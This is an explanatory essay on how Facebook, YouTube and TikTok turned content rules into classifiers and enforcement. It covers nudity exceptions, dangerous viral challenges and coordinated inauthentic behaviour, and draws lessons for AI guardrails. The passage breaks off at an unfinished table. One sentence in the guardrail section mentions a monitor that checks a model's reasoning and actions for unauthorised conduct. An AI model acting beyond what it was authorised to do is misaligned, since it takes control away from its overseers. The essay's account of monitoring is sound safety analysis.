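# How platform content policies adapted to new harms, and what AI guardrails can learn from them

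## What is a harm category, and how does a written rule become a working filter?

Content moderation means deciding which posts, images and videos an online platform will carry, and acting on those it will not. Platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and TikTok do this under a content policy, the written rules on what users may post. AI developers now have similar written rules on what people may ask a model to do and what it may produce. A content policy consists largely of harm categories, which are named classes of forbidden or restricted content or conduct, such as adult nudity or incitement to violence. Each category has a definition that reviewers and software can apply to a particular item. The full list of categories is the policy's taxonomy.

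Almost no technology company had a dedicated moderation team before the early 2000s, according to *The Evolution of Trust & Safety* by the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA). Site owners removed spam and abuse case by case, often without published rules. As social media increased the scale of the job, the large companies hired policy teams, then thousands of moderators, then engineers to automate the moderators' work.

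*Community Guidelines Make this the Best Party on the Internet* (Schaffner, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024) collected the policies of 43 of the largest platforms on copyright, harmful speech and misleading content, and found that platforms rarely define explicitly what they intend to moderate. It cites the legal scholar Kate Klonick's distinction between a standard ("don't drive too fast") and a rule (a speed limit of 65 miles per hour). Much of the text in platforms' public policies is closer to a standard, but a filter needs something closer to a rule. Most of the work described below consists of turning standards into rules.

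### From the public text to the reviewer's instructions

Facebook's ban on nudity is a good rule to follow through the whole process because it has an exception that proved hard to automate. In 2020 the company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, told users not to post images of nude adults. It counted uncovered female nipples as nudity, except in health-related situations such as breast cancer awareness. Meta's current policy, *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity*, keeps the exception but now makes finer distinctions. Meta leaves up a photograph of a bare breast in a medical context but adds a label warning that it may be sensitive. It shows images of gender confirmation surgery only to adults, and it removes photographs of explicit sexual activity even when the context is medical. A reviewer therefore has to choose the right action from several within one category.

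Reviewers work from longer instructions than the public used to see. Facebook first released its instructions with *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process* (2018). Meta says its reviewers also have on-screen notes that define particular words and a tool that highlights slurs by region. Writing instructions that many people will read the same way is slow. According to Google (2022), staff at its subsidiary YouTube revise draft guidelines until a large and varied group of moderators can apply them accurately, which can take a few months. The findings are used to train the software only after that.

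A platform's public policy and its internal guidance for reviewers can conflict. In December 2025 an Instagram user in Brazil posted a video that a woman had filmed on a bus, showing the man beside her holding his genitals through his clothes. The caption gave the route and warned other women. Meta's public policy acknowledged that survivors need to share their experiences, but its internal guidance treated any depiction of public masturbation that identified the man as a violation, even when the user posted it to condemn him. Reviewers followed the guidance and took the video down after more than 150,000 views, and another reviewer rejected the user's appeal. The Oversight Board, a body Meta created in 2020 that issues binding rulings on individual posts and non-binding advice on policy, overturned the removal in *Posts Condemning Bus Harassment* (2026). A classifier trained on those reviewers'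 decisions would learn the internal rule, regardless of what the public policy said.

### Why the classifier never reads the rule

A safety classifier is a model that judges whether a piece of content falls into a harm category. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes the usual way of making one. People label a large number of items under the guidelines, and engineers then train a model on the labelled set. For each of thousands of examples, the model produces a score, and its internal weights are adjusted to move that score towards the label. The policy text is not part of the input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) states that "the classifier never actually sees the safety policy". The model can only learn patterns that distinguish the examples with one label from those with another.

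A classifier therefore learns an exception only from examples of it. Suppose a training set has 10,000 images of bare breasts, of which five are cancer-awareness posters that reviewers marked as allowed. A model that labels every image a violation will still get 9,995 right, and training will do very little to correct the other five. The written exception in the policy doesn't help, because the model isn't given the policy text.

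The labels can also be wrong. In its guide to automation, TSPA rates trained moderators as the most reliable labellers because they know the policy best, but many companies use contractors or crowdsourcing sites. User reports are less reliable, since users often misunderstand the rules and some file false reports to harass people. Even experts have to make judgment calls on borderline items, so some teams take a vote among several labellers. A classifier can also score well for a bad reason. In TSPA's example, a spam detector relies on the format of the biggest spammer's email addresses, so its performance would drop suddenly if the spammer changed the format.

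This way of building classifiers also fixes the taxonomy in place. As *CoPE* (2025) points out, a change of policy means collecting new labelled data and paying for retraining. (OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, which take the written policy as an input alongside the content, are an attempt to avoid that step.)

### Threshold, human review and appeal

A trained classifier usually outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each item. The platform then chooses a threshold, the score above which it acts. In TSPA's example, a platform automatically removes posts that score above 0.99 for hate speech and queues those between 0.8 and 0.99 for human review. Raising the threshold misses more hate speech, while lowering it flags more innocent posts. Meta (2022) says its prediction model is separate from the system that chooses the action (deletion, demotion or human review). This separation lets a company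 adjust how severely it enforces a rule without retraining the model.

Posts that the classifier can't label with confidence go to human reviewers. Meta's *How review teams work* gives bullying as a typical case, because the same words can be an insult or a joke between friends. Meta routes such posts to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, who can pass them up to the policy team. The reviewers' decisions become training examples for the next version of the classifier.

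In October 2020, the automated filter for Facebook's nudity rule wrongly removed a breast cancer awareness post from Instagram. A user in Brazil had posted a pink image for the country's breast cancer campaign, with eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples. A classifier trained to find nudity in photos flagged the post, and Facebook's systems removed it without human review. Those systems had failed to detect the words "Breast Cancer", in Portuguese, at the top of the image. The user appealed, but Facebook had cut its review capacity because of the pandemic, and humans were not reviewing every appeal. The Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* records that Facebook noticed the mistake only after the Board took the case. Facebook restored the post in early December, after the campaign had ended.

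The Board formally overturned the removal on January 28, 2021, and Meta dates Facebook's response to February 25. In July 2021 the company deployed a better method of recognising, from text, that a post was about breast cancer. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that over 30 days in early 2023 the method helped send 2,500 more posts to human review that the system would previously have removed. This is decent evidence that the change had an effect, but it does not show what share of awareness posts were still removed.

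The Board had less success on appeals. It had asked Meta to let users appeal automated nudity removals to a human, but Meta declined after assessing feasibility, as the Board noted in a later case about breast self-examination. Human involvement may shrink further. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, from March 2026, describes a plan to move to "AI-first enforcement" wherever newer systems consistently outperform the existing ones in tests. Staff will still write the policies and decide the most serious cases, and users will still be able to appeal.

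Meta reviews its enforcement mistakes each week. If a harm is missing from the Community Standards, it rewrites the policy with outside experts. If an internal list of slurs has a gap, it updates the documentation and trains reviewers. Neither remedy would have kept the breast cancer post up in the Brazilian case, because the public rule already allowed it and the error came from the limits of what the software could recognise.

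### The layers of an AI guardrail

AI developers have adopted much of this machinery. Platforms judge content that users have already made, but AI developers can also act before the content exists, by changing how the model responds. A guardrail here is a check around an AI model that screens what goes in or comes out and can block, change or flag it. Guardrails work alongside several other protections, which Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes for its Claude models.

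The usage policy comes first. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists conduct forbidden to all users under fifteen headings, from weapons development to deceptive campaigns, with examples for each. Anthropic then uses safety training to teach the model to decline certain requests and to handle subjects such as self-harm with care. Before release, it tests the result against the policy.

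Classifiers then run while people use the model. An input classifier screens the request, and an output classifier screens the response in case the model's training has failed. At Anthropic, these classifiers are Claude models, either fine-tuned for the job or just given instructions. If one detects a likely attempt to write malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer.

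Anthropic monitors accounts for misuse that no single message would reveal. It summarizes many interactions and looks for patterns across them, since an automated influence operation, for example, may consist of requests that each look harmless. Penalties range from a warning to account termination.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for one of the company's most capable models: refusals by the model, system-level monitors, and detection after the fact. OpenAI has added a monitor that inspects the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is doing something unauthorised, a problem with no real counterpart in moderating posts. Readers of such documents need to know which layer a score refers to, because OpenAI runs its main content-safety tests on the model without the system-level safeguards, and those figures reflect only the model's training.

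A filter need not match the policy it enforces, and sometimes the developer intends the mismatch. Anthropic tells users that encountering a block "does not by itself indicate a violation of the Usage Policy". Its filters for cyber misuse can stop legitimate security work, and people who do that work can apply for adjusted access. Anthropic made these filters broader than its policy on purpose, unlike Instagram's nudity classifier, which was broader than its rule by mistake.

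### Precision, recall and prevalence

Suppose users send a model 1,000,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful, so the prevalence of the harm is 0.01%. Suppose also that a classifier has 99% recall, meaning it flags 99% of the harmful messages, and a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning it flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
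| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful. Here it is 99 divided by 10,098, or about 1%. About 99 of every 100 flagged messages come from people who did nothing wrong, even though both of the classifier's headline numbers look excellent. Precision is this low because the harm is rare. If 10,000 of the million messages were harmful, the same classifier would produce 9,900 correct flags and 9,900 wrong ones, and precision would be 50%. To reach 50% at the original prevalence, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

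New harms usually start out rare, so their filters start at the bad end of this range. One remedy is to check flagged messages a second time. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers with high recall to pick out relevant content, and a slower model to examine it. If a second classifier with the same error rates checked the 10,098 flagged messages, and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about 98 correct flags and 100 wrong ones would remain. The real gain is smaller, because different classifiers often wrongly flag the same harmless messages.

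*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 filtering systems across 11 harm categories and found that the best detected 93–96% of harmful content with few false positives. The comparison is careful and also covers speed and cost, but its test set has 1,100 harmful messages and only 300 harmless ones, whereas live traffic is mostly harmless. It also leaves out borderline cases. A filter that made no mistakes on those 300 messages could still have an actual false-positive rate of nearly 1%, the rate used in the calculation above.

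Recall is harder still to measure in live use, since nobody has a full list of what the filter missed. Platforms often publish a different number. Meta's *How technology detects violations* states that for most categories, its technology finds more than 90% of the content the company acts on before any user reports it. This figure leaves out content that neither the software nor a user found, so a platform could report 90% while missing half of the violations on its site.

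### Four dates for comparing cases

Comparing a viral challenge with a propaganda network or a new misuse of AI requires the same four dates for each: the date of the first documented harm, the date the company wrote a rule against it, the date a detector could find it reliably, and the date someone measured whether people encountered less of it. Detection lag is the time from the first date to the third.

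The four dates are less certain than they look. A harm has often gone on for some time before anyone documents it, although a few cases, such as the livestreamed video of the 2019 Christchurch mosque shootings, began at a time known to the minute. Companies announce a detector's launch far more readily than they publish its recall, so the third date is often the earliest one possible. The order can also vary, because a platform may catch something under an old, general rule and write the specific one later.

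The breast cancer case can be dated in the same way if the wrongful removal counts as the harm. The first documented error was in October 2020, when the written exception already existed. Improved detection arrived in July 2021, a lag of about nine months. The only measurement of its effect cited above comes from February and March 2023, more than a year and a half later.

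## How did platforms come to ban dangerous viral challenges?

A viral challenge is a stunt that people film themselves doing and post online so that others will copy it. Most are harmless. In the ice bucket challenge of 2014, people tipped ice water over their heads to raise awareness of the nerve disease ALS. A few can kill, and in January 2019 YouTube added a section to its guidelines specifically to ban those. For at least a year before that, it had handled them under a more general rule.

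### From Tide Pods to a written rule

In the Tide Pod challenge, teenagers ate packets of liquid laundry detergent. YouTube removed videos of it in early 2018, according to Engadget's *YouTube bans dangerous challenges and pranks*. In the fire challenge, people set themselves on fire. YouTube dealt with such stunts under its existing ban on content that encouraged dangerous activities. It removed some videos and left others up with an age limit and no advertising, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Bans Stunts Like Particularly Risky ‘Bird Box,’ Tide Pod Challenges*.

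The next craze came from *Bird Box*, a Netflix film whose characters have to go about blindfolded. Viewers began filming themselves doing everyday things with their eyes covered. *YouTube Bans Dangerous Stunts and Emotionally Distressing Pranks* (Meyer, 2019) reports that in early January 2019 YouTube was taking down videos in which parents blindfolded their children, and one clip reportedly showed a toddler hitting a wall. On January 7, a teenager in Layton, Utah, crashed while driving with her eyes covered. Four days later, the local police posted about the crash and said that nobody was hurt. Neowin's *YouTube bolsters policy against dangerous content, including the Bird Box challenge* reproduces the post.

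YouTube announced its new guidelines on January 15, eight days after the crash. The crash probably affected the timing at most, although press reports linked the two events. A YouTube spokesperson told Tubefilter that the update had been in development for months because more users were attempting risky stunts and video makers had asked for clearer rules on pranks. That fits YouTube's process, in which testing a draft on moderators can take a few months.

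YouTube's update banned challenges with "an apparent risk of death" (quoted in Associated Press, 2019). If children took part, an imminent risk of injury was enough. The update also banned pranks, such as fake home invasions, if the victim perceived a danger of serious physical injury, even when no danger existed. Pranks that caused children severe emotional distress were banned too, which YouTube defined as "something so bad that it could leave the child traumatized for life" (quoted in Schumacher, 2019, *YouTube bans dangerous 'challenge' videos*).

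A phrase like "severe emotional distress" leaves much to the reviewer's judgment, so YouTube published examples of allowed and banned pranks. Parents could still film their children opening terrible Christmas presents, but could not trick a child into believing that a parent had died, according to The Next Web's *YouTube is cracking down on dangerous pranks and stunts* (2019).

For the first two months, YouTube removed new videos that broke the rules but gave their owners no strike. It also removed older offending videos without a strike. A user who received three strikes within 90 days lost the whole channel.

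### Why the rule describes a risk and not a challenge

YouTube called the January 2019 update a clarification of what it already prohibited. That was accurate for the Tide Pod challenge, since the company had been removing those videos a year earlier. The description was also convenient, because announcing a new ban would have meant conceding that earlier videos were allowed. But the two-month grace period fits badly with this account. If the old wording had made the limits plain, YouTube would have had little reason to withhold strikes. The old policy was a standard, in Klonick's sense, and the update moved it some way towards a rule.

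The tests describe kinds of danger, with the Tide Pod and fire challenges only as examples. YouTube's announcement did not mention Bird Box. Tubefilter first ran a headline saying that YouTube had banned the Bird Box challenge, then corrected it after the company clarified. It is sensible to define the ban by the danger rather than by the name of the challenge. A ban on the Bird Box challenge by name would have covered people looking for the fridge blindfolded, who run little risk, as well as people driving blindfolded, who may kill someone. It also would not have covered the next dangerous stunt.

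YouTube has kept this design. Its *Harmful or dangerous content policy* now bans "challenges that pose an imminent risk of physical injury", a lower bar than an apparent risk of death and close to the wording that applied to children in 2019. The policy lists dangers such as asphyxiation, burning and swallowing harmful substances. YouTube gives detergent eating, the fire challenge and the hot water challenge as examples, and tells users that the list is incomplete. Blindfolds are not on the list, but a separate ban on extremely dangerous driving would cover the Utah crash.

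The policy also allows exceptions depending on context. Footage of a dangerous challenge can stay up, with an age limit, if a commentator describes how many people it has seriously injured. A caption saying "Don't try this at home" is not enough. First offenders now usually get a warning, which expires after 90 days if they take a short training course and don't break the same policy again.

### Did the rule make later challenges easier to catch?

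When a rule covers a kind of risk, the company doesn't have to write a new policy for each new stunt. A reviewer who sees a teenager pouring boiling water on a friend can remove the video the same day. The rule is much less useful for automated detection. A conventional classifier isn't given the policy, so one trained on videos of people eating detergent won't necessarily flag a video of someone driving blindfolded, even though both belong to the same harm category.

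Choking videos are a fair test of enforcement because the policy has long been clear about them. The January 2019 guidelines mentioned "choking games", and the current policy lists them first among its examples of asphyxiation. In *Bogard v. TikTok*, a group of parents sued YouTube and TikTok for failing to act on videos that users had reported. One plaintiff had been reporting choking videos to YouTube for several years, according to a summary of the complaint by *Class Action*. The parents say they received automated replies that the videos broke no rules. They also cite a study, commissioned by the Becca Schmill Foundation, in which the two companies' reporting tools dealt effectively with fewer than 5% of users' concerns.

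These are one side's allegations, and the courts have not examined the facts. The response rate to reports also doesn't measure recall, because a platform might find most choking videos by itself and still handle the remaining complaints badly. Law360's *BOGARD et al v. TIKTOK INC. et al* (2025) reports that a federal judge in California dismissed the suit in December 2025 without allowing the parents to amend it. The parents appealed, and in August 2026 they told the appeals court that the videos were evidence of a defective reporting tool, not the defect itself, according to MLex's *Plaintiffs urge US appeals court to revive product liability case* (2026).

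There is no good evidence that the 2019 rule helped YouTube find dangerous challenge videos. Showing that it did would require comparing how many of these videos people saw before and after the rule, and neither the press coverage of the announcement nor the lawsuit includes such a figure. The rule very likely did make decisions quicker and easier to defend once a reviewer was looking at a video.

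### How common are dangerous challenges?

In 2021, TikTok tried to measure the problem by commissioning a report from Praesidio Safeguarding, a child-protection agency. The agency's director, Zoe Hilton, wrote the report, and a panel of 12 youth safety experts reviewed it. The survey behind the report covered 5,400 teenagers aged 13 to 17, 4,500 parents and 1,000 educators, according to CTV News' *Teens participate in online challenges, hoaxes for views and to impress peers*.

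The researchers asked the teenagers to rate a challenge they had recently seen. *Helping our community stay safe while having fun on TikTok* (Evans, 2021) reports that 48% called it safe, 32% saw some risk but still thought it safe, 14% called it risky and dangerous, and 3% called it very dangerous. Far fewer teenagers took part in challenges than watched them. According to *TikTok releases report on teen safety* (Konstantinovic, 2021), about 21% had joined in a challenge of any kind, and only 0.3% had tried one they rated very dangerous.

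The 0.3% figure is only partly reassuring. In a sample of 5,400, it represents about 16 teenagers, too few to say much about who they were. Among a million teenagers, the same rate would mean 3,000 attempts at something very dangerous. The true rate could well be higher, because the figure relies on teenagers' own judgement of danger and the survey could not include anyone who had died. It also leaves out children under 13. TikTok paid for the research, though Evans, then its head of safety public policy in Europe, warned against treating the 0.3% as "job done".

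TikTok announced several changes along with the results. The most interesting was to its detection software, which already alerted safety staff when rule-breaking content under a particular hashtag suddenly increased. TikTok extended the software to cover potentially dangerous behaviour. For example, people normally use #FoodChallenge to share recipes. If videos that broke the rules suddenly increased under that tag, the software would alert staff, who would look for the cause.

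An alarm of this kind can catch a stunt that nobody has named yet, because it responds to a change in volume. It still needs a classifier, a reviewer or a user to recognise some of the videos as violations, so a new stunt that all of them overlook would produce no spike. Evans gave no figures on how often the alerts had worked.

### Momo, and the harm that warnings do

TikTok also began removing some warnings about challenges, because warnings can spread a hoax, as they did with Momo. In February 2019, parents, schools and newspapers in Britain passed on alarms about "Momo", a bulging-eyed figure that supposedly appeared in children's videos and messages and ordered children to hurt themselves. British charities called the story a hoax, and YouTube said it had seen no recent evidence of videos promoting the challenge.

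In *What are dangerous online hoaxes and challenges*, published on Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, Hilton describes a type of story in which a hidden villain, in some versions "a spectral being with superpowers", leads children through a series of tasks that ends in self-harm or suicide. The villain does not exist, and the story spreads mostly through people who want to protect children. Parents who receive a warning forward it to be safe, and each copy carries the challenge's name, and often the frightening picture, to families who had never heard of it. Hwb's *Advice for schools* tells teachers to avoid naming a challenge, since a warning may lead more pupils and parents to search for it.

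Hoax challenges can cause real distress. In TikTok's survey, 31% of the teenagers who had come across self-harm hoaxes reported a negative effect, and 63% of those, or about one in five of everyone exposed, said it had affected their mental health. The question did not separate the hoaxes from the warnings about them, so it is unclear how much of the harm the warnings caused. Parents were aware of the dilemma over whether to warn, and 56% said they would not mention a self-harm hoax unless their teenager raised it first.

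TikTok responded by removing "alarmist warnings" that treat a self-harm hoax as real, while keeping posts that try to calm people down or correct the story. Human reviewers can apply this distinction, but it is hard for software because a panicked warning and a careful debunking use the same name and picture and many of the same words.

Momo is also a reason to write rules about kinds of risk rather than individual challenges. A platform that had hastily banned "the Momo challenge" would have lent official credibility to something hardly anyone was doing.

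### The blackout challenge and *Anderson v. TikTok*

A company can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real danger as a rumour. In 2021 Michael Beckerman, then TikTok's head of public policy, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had not found "any evidence of a blackout challenge on TikTok at all", according to the advocacy group Eagle Forum. The blackout challenge encourages people to choke themselves with a belt or something similar until they pass out. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after trying it on December 7, 2021, according to the complaint her mother filed the following May (Anderson, 2022).

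The complaint alleges that TikTok's algorithm put a blackout video on Nylah's For You Page, the feed of videos the app selects for each user. It also alleges that TikTok knew the challenge was spreading and that several children had already died after seeing it there. A trial court dismissed the case in 2022 under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the US law that protects online services from liability for information "provided by another". On August 27, 2024, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit revived it.

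In *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc* (2024), Judge Shwartz wrote for the Third Circuit that Section 230 covers only other people's speech. Weeks earlier, the Supreme Court had held in *Moody v. NetChoice* that a platform that selects and arranges posts according to its own editorial judgement is producing its own expression, which the First Amendment protects. The Third Circuit reasoned that a feed that is the platform's own speech under the First Amendment must also be its own speech under Section 230. TikTok could therefore be sued for recommending the video, even though a user had made it.

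The judges took the allegations as true to decide whether the case could continue, and they did not find TikTok liable. They also stressed that Nylah had not searched for the video. If she had, they wrote, TikTok might have looked more like a repository of other people's content. The panel's third member, Judge Matey, agreed that the suit could go ahead but would have relied on the older meaning of the statute. On Matey's reading, TikTok is immune for hosting such videos but can be liable for knowingly distributing and recommending them.

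Critics object to extending *Moody*'s First Amendment reasoning to Section 230. Calvert (2026) argues in *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* that a right to arrange other people's posts does not turn each post into the platform's own speech. The objection is serious because *Moody* did not address Section 230, and the Third Circuit's conclusion depends entirely on that extension. The court acknowledged that its holding might depart from the earlier views of other appeals courts.

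The law was still unsettled in mid-2026. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation had moved Anderson's case into the social media suits grouped before a federal court in California, although she argued that that court would not let her gather evidence on the challenge claims. California falls under a different appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, which the Anderson ruling does not bind. In April 2026 two Ninth Circuit judges argued for narrowing the immunity for personalised algorithms, but in August the court let some 2,400 social media addiction suits proceed without ruling on Section 230, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*.

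If other courts follow the Third Circuit, platforms will have a strong reason to treat recommending a video differently from hosting it. A company could set a low threshold for keeping a suspected choking video out of children's feeds and a higher one for deleting it. It could then act on videos of a new stunt before its classifier could identify them reliably.

### The four dates

The date of the first documented harm depends on the stunt. YouTube was removing Tide Pod videos by early 2018, but researchers had been warning about choking videos on the site since at least 2009, according to California Insider's *Dangerous Games*. YouTube's specific rule against dangerous challenges dates from January 15, 2019, about a year after the Tide Pod removals and roughly a decade after the choking warnings. By 2018, however, YouTube could already act under its general ban.

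No one has documented when YouTube or TikTok became able to find dangerous challenges reliably. The closest available date is November 2021, when TikTok launched its expanded hashtag alerts, but the launch doesn't show that detection was reliable. If Anderson's complaint is right, TikTok recommended a choking video to a ten-year-old within weeks of that launch, about twelve years after the warnings about YouTube.

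The fourth date, when someone measured whether people encountered less of the harm, is missing too. TikTok's survey took place only once, before the changes it led to. California Insider cites one count in which deaths from choking games have fallen considerably since 2020 and 2021. It adds that such games tend to come in cycles, so the fall may have had little to do with the platforms.

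## Why did covert influence campaigns need a rule about conduct, not content?

A covert influence campaign is an organised attempt to sway public opinion by people who hide their identity, usually behind networks of fake accounts that pose as ordinary citizens. The Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian "troll farm", did this on Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and other sites to influence the 2016 US presidential election. Before that election, platforms generally had no clear policy against such operations and no team formally in charge of preventing them, according to François and douek's *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting* (2021).

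Facebook had one older rule that applied, which required people to use the names they are known by. Facebook told the Senate in November 2017 that this authenticity policy was the basis of its investigation into the IRA. The rule let a reviewer remove a fake account that someone had noticed, but it made no one responsible for finding out whether 200 fake accounts belonged to the same operation.

In April 2017, three members of Facebook's security team published a white paper, *Information Operations and Facebook* (Weedon, Nuland and Stamos, 2017). They defined an information operation as action by a government or other organised group to distort political sentiment, usually for a strategic goal. They called fake accounts that manipulate political discussion "false amplifiers". They estimated that between September and December 2016, content from accounts that Facebook linked to such operations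 made up less than 0.1% of the total reach of civic content on the site.

Five months later, Stamos (2017), then Facebook's chief security officer, disclosed that about 470 fake accounts and Pages had spent roughly $100,000 on 3,000 ads between June 2015 and May 2017. He said only that the accounts probably operated from Russia, while PBS named the IRA. Twitter then checked the accounts that Facebook had shared and found that 22 had corresponding accounts on Twitter. Google published its findings on October 30, the day before a congressional hearing, and Reddit did not do so until March 2018.

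### Why a single post is weak evidence

Most of the 3,000 ads were about race, immigration, gun rights and LGBT issues, and did not mention the election or a candidate. Their views came from across the political spectrum. An American with strong views could have posted much the same things without breaking any rule.

A classifier that judges posts one at a time can't separate a covert campaign's posts from identical posts by real users. Suppose an account run by Russia's Internet Research Agency posts a picture calling for tighter border controls, and a Texan who agrees with it posts a copy. Only the first post is part of the campaign, but a model that sees just the picture has to give both the same score, so no threshold will remove one and keep the other. CJR's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2021) reports that Facebook's security staff had seen deceptive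 campaigns reuse real people's posts to build an audience, and real people share memes without knowing that influence operators had made them.

Fact-checking doesn't solve the problem either. Gleicher, then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, wrote in the October 2019 policy update *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* that most of what these campaigns share is not provably false and would be acceptable political speech from an honest source.

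### Signals from accounts and networks

Investigators therefore look at how accounts behave, both individually and as a group. A single account may post the same text repeatedly or suddenly post far more than before. In a network, someone may create many accounts at once, or accounts may coordinate to leave matching comments and like the same posts. Weedon and colleagues reported that better detection of such patterns had allowed Facebook to act against more than 30,000 fake accounts in France by April 13, 2017. Looking for bots would not have been enough, because people ran most of the fake political accounts by hand and knew the language and politics of the country they were targeting.

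One such signal is weak evidence on its own. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a covert network. Suppose also that a suspicious pattern, such as posting the same link in ten groups within a minute, appears in half of the network's accounts and in 1% of genuine ones. Only about one in 200 accounts with this pattern would belong to the network. If an account showed three patterns, each equally strong and independent of the others, the probability would rise to about 93%. The real gain is smaller because the patterns are not fully independent, since genuine, enthusiastic campaigners also tend to post the same links at the same time and in the same places.

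Facebook ran into the problem of weak signals in 2017, when it searched for political ads that might have come from Russia. One criterion was an account with a US internet address and its language set to Russian, which also describes many Russian speakers living in the United States. The search found about 2,200 ads, but Stamos noted that they did not necessarily break any policy or law.

A link between accounts is much stronger evidence if honest users would rarely produce it by chance. In July 2018, investigators were following up on IRA accounts that Facebook had disabled the year before. One had shared an event created by a Page called "Resisters", and an IRA account had also been an administrator of that Page for just seven minutes. Facebook (2018) reports that these traces helped investigators find a network of eight Pages, 17 profiles and seven Instagram accounts. The operators had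 used VPNs and internet phone services to avoid being traced, and had paid other people to place their ads. Even this kind of lead was unreliable, because the IRA had also interacted with many legitimate Pages, and some leads turned up nothing.

The Resisters case also shows how honest people become part of such a network. The Page organised a protest in Washington, which five legitimate Pages agreed to co-host and more than 600 users said they would attend. Facebook disabled the event and contacted the administrators of the five Pages.

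Coordination alone can't be the offence, because fundraising drives and grassroots campaigns depend on it too, as Gleicher and Rodriguez acknowledged in *Removing Additional Inauthentic Activity from Facebook* in October 2018. They argued that legitimate groups, unlike covert campaigns, are open about who they are and what they are doing. A workable rule therefore needed to require deception as well as coordination.

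### From a rule about the IRA to a rule about behaviour

Facebook first tried banning the organisation itself, Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA). On April 3, 2018, it removed 70 Facebook accounts, 65 Instagram accounts and 138 Pages "solely because they were controlled by the IRA", Stamos wrote in *Authenticity Matters*. Because the rule was about the actor, it applied regardless of what the Pages posted. Of the Pages that had content, 95% were in Russian, and some of the material promoted Russian culture and tourism.

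Such a rule works only when the company can prove who is behind an account, and by July it couldn't. In a note published with the Resisters removals, Stamos listed four kinds of evidence for attributing a campaign: political motives, signs of coordination, characteristic techniques and technical traces. He thought a company should not judge the motives of states. Some of the techniques matched the IRA's, but the press and Facebook had described those so widely that another group could have copied them. The technical traces were too weak, and Facebook declined to name a culprit.

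Facebook removed the network anyway, under the new term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" (CIB), which it described as networks of accounts that mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. The company could enforce this rule without knowing whether the operators were Russian. The term had not fully settled, since in the same month Facebook (2018) removed 196 Pages and 87 accounts in Brazil for violating its "authenticity policies". According to François and douek, Facebook had also considered "coordinated inauthentic activity", but preferred the acronym CIB to CIA.

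Facebook's October 2019 update divided the offence by seriousness. CIB now meant a campaign in which fake accounts were central. If the campaign was domestic and non-governmental, Facebook would remove the accounts, Pages and groups directly involved, including the authentic ones. If a foreign actor or a government was responsible, Facebook would also remove everything else that belonged to the people and organisations behind it. Spam and fake engagement that did not rely mainly on fake accounts could bring a warning, a temporary restriction or lower ranking.

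Gleicher wrote that Facebook acted on behaviour, "not based on who the actors behind it are or what they say". This was true of the decision to remove a network, but the severity of the penalty did depend on who the actors were. Facebook later defended the distinction, arguing in a 2021 report quoted by The Stack that treating a foreign government like a political committee that is vague about which Pages it controls would punish the committee too harshly or the government too lightly. That is a good reason for having different penalties, but it requires Facebook to identify who is behind a network, a problem the CIB rule had avoided.

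### When the accounts are real

The CIB rule did not work against people who organised under their own names. After a crowd attacked the US Congress on January 6, 2021, Facebook staff examined the "Stop the Steal" campaign that had preceded the attack. According to CJR, they concluded in an internal report, which later leaked, that the company's emphasis on fake accounts had kept it from acting against real people who were plotting an insurrection.

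Facebook announced a further rule, against "coordinated social harm", on September 16, 2021. *Removing New Types of Harmful Networks* (Gleicher, 2021) defined this as the work of networks of mostly authentic users who organise to break Facebook's rules systematically and cause harm on or off the platform. Facebook reasoned that a tightly organised group can do far more damage than any of its posts would alone. The rule let Facebook reduce the reach of the group's core accounts or disable them. Unlike the CIB rule, it still depended on content, because the members' posts had to break some other policy first, such as the bans on hate speech and incitement to violence.

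Facebook first used the rule against part of Querdenken, a German movement that opposed COVID-19 restrictions and had links to violence against journalists, police and medical staff. The company said it needed the rule because some movements caused harm deliberately but did not qualify as "dangerous organizations", which it already banned. It did not ban Querdenken. The Nation Thailand's *Facebook announces new policy against coordinated social harm* (2021) reports that the company removed fewer than 150 accounts and Pages.

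The removals came days before Germany's federal election. Researchers at Reset, a British non-profit that often criticizes social media companies, had already been monitoring the accounts. They concluded that Facebook had removed only a small portion of the Querdenken material and mainly wanted to impress policymakers, according to an Associated Press report in The Herald. Facebook replied that it had never intended a blanket ban. Reset also found that many of the removed comments came from people arguing against Querdenken. This criticism is more important because it applies to the method itself. When a platform deletes a whole group, it also deletes the replies of everyone who went there to disagree.

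The legal scholar Amélie Heldt raised a different objection in Verfassungsblog's *Facebook suspends accounts of German Covid-19-deniers* (2021), which was that users could not have known about the category because it had not existed in law or in Facebook's terms until the company used it. Heldt also questioned punishing people for belonging to a network without looking at what each had done. But Heldt conceded that the accounts had already broken older rules, and the small number of removals suggested some restraint. The lack of notice would have been much harder to excuse if Facebook had removed people who had broken no other rule.

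### Four platforms, four definitions

By the end of 2018, Facebook, Twitter, Google and Reddit all had policies on influence campaigns and had begun to publish what they found, but they disagreed on what counted as a campaign. The table gives each company's term, its test for reporting a campaign and the number of campaigns it had disclosed by August 31, 2021. The figures come from Disinfodex, a public database, as cited by François and douek.

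| Platform | Term | Test | Campaigns disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
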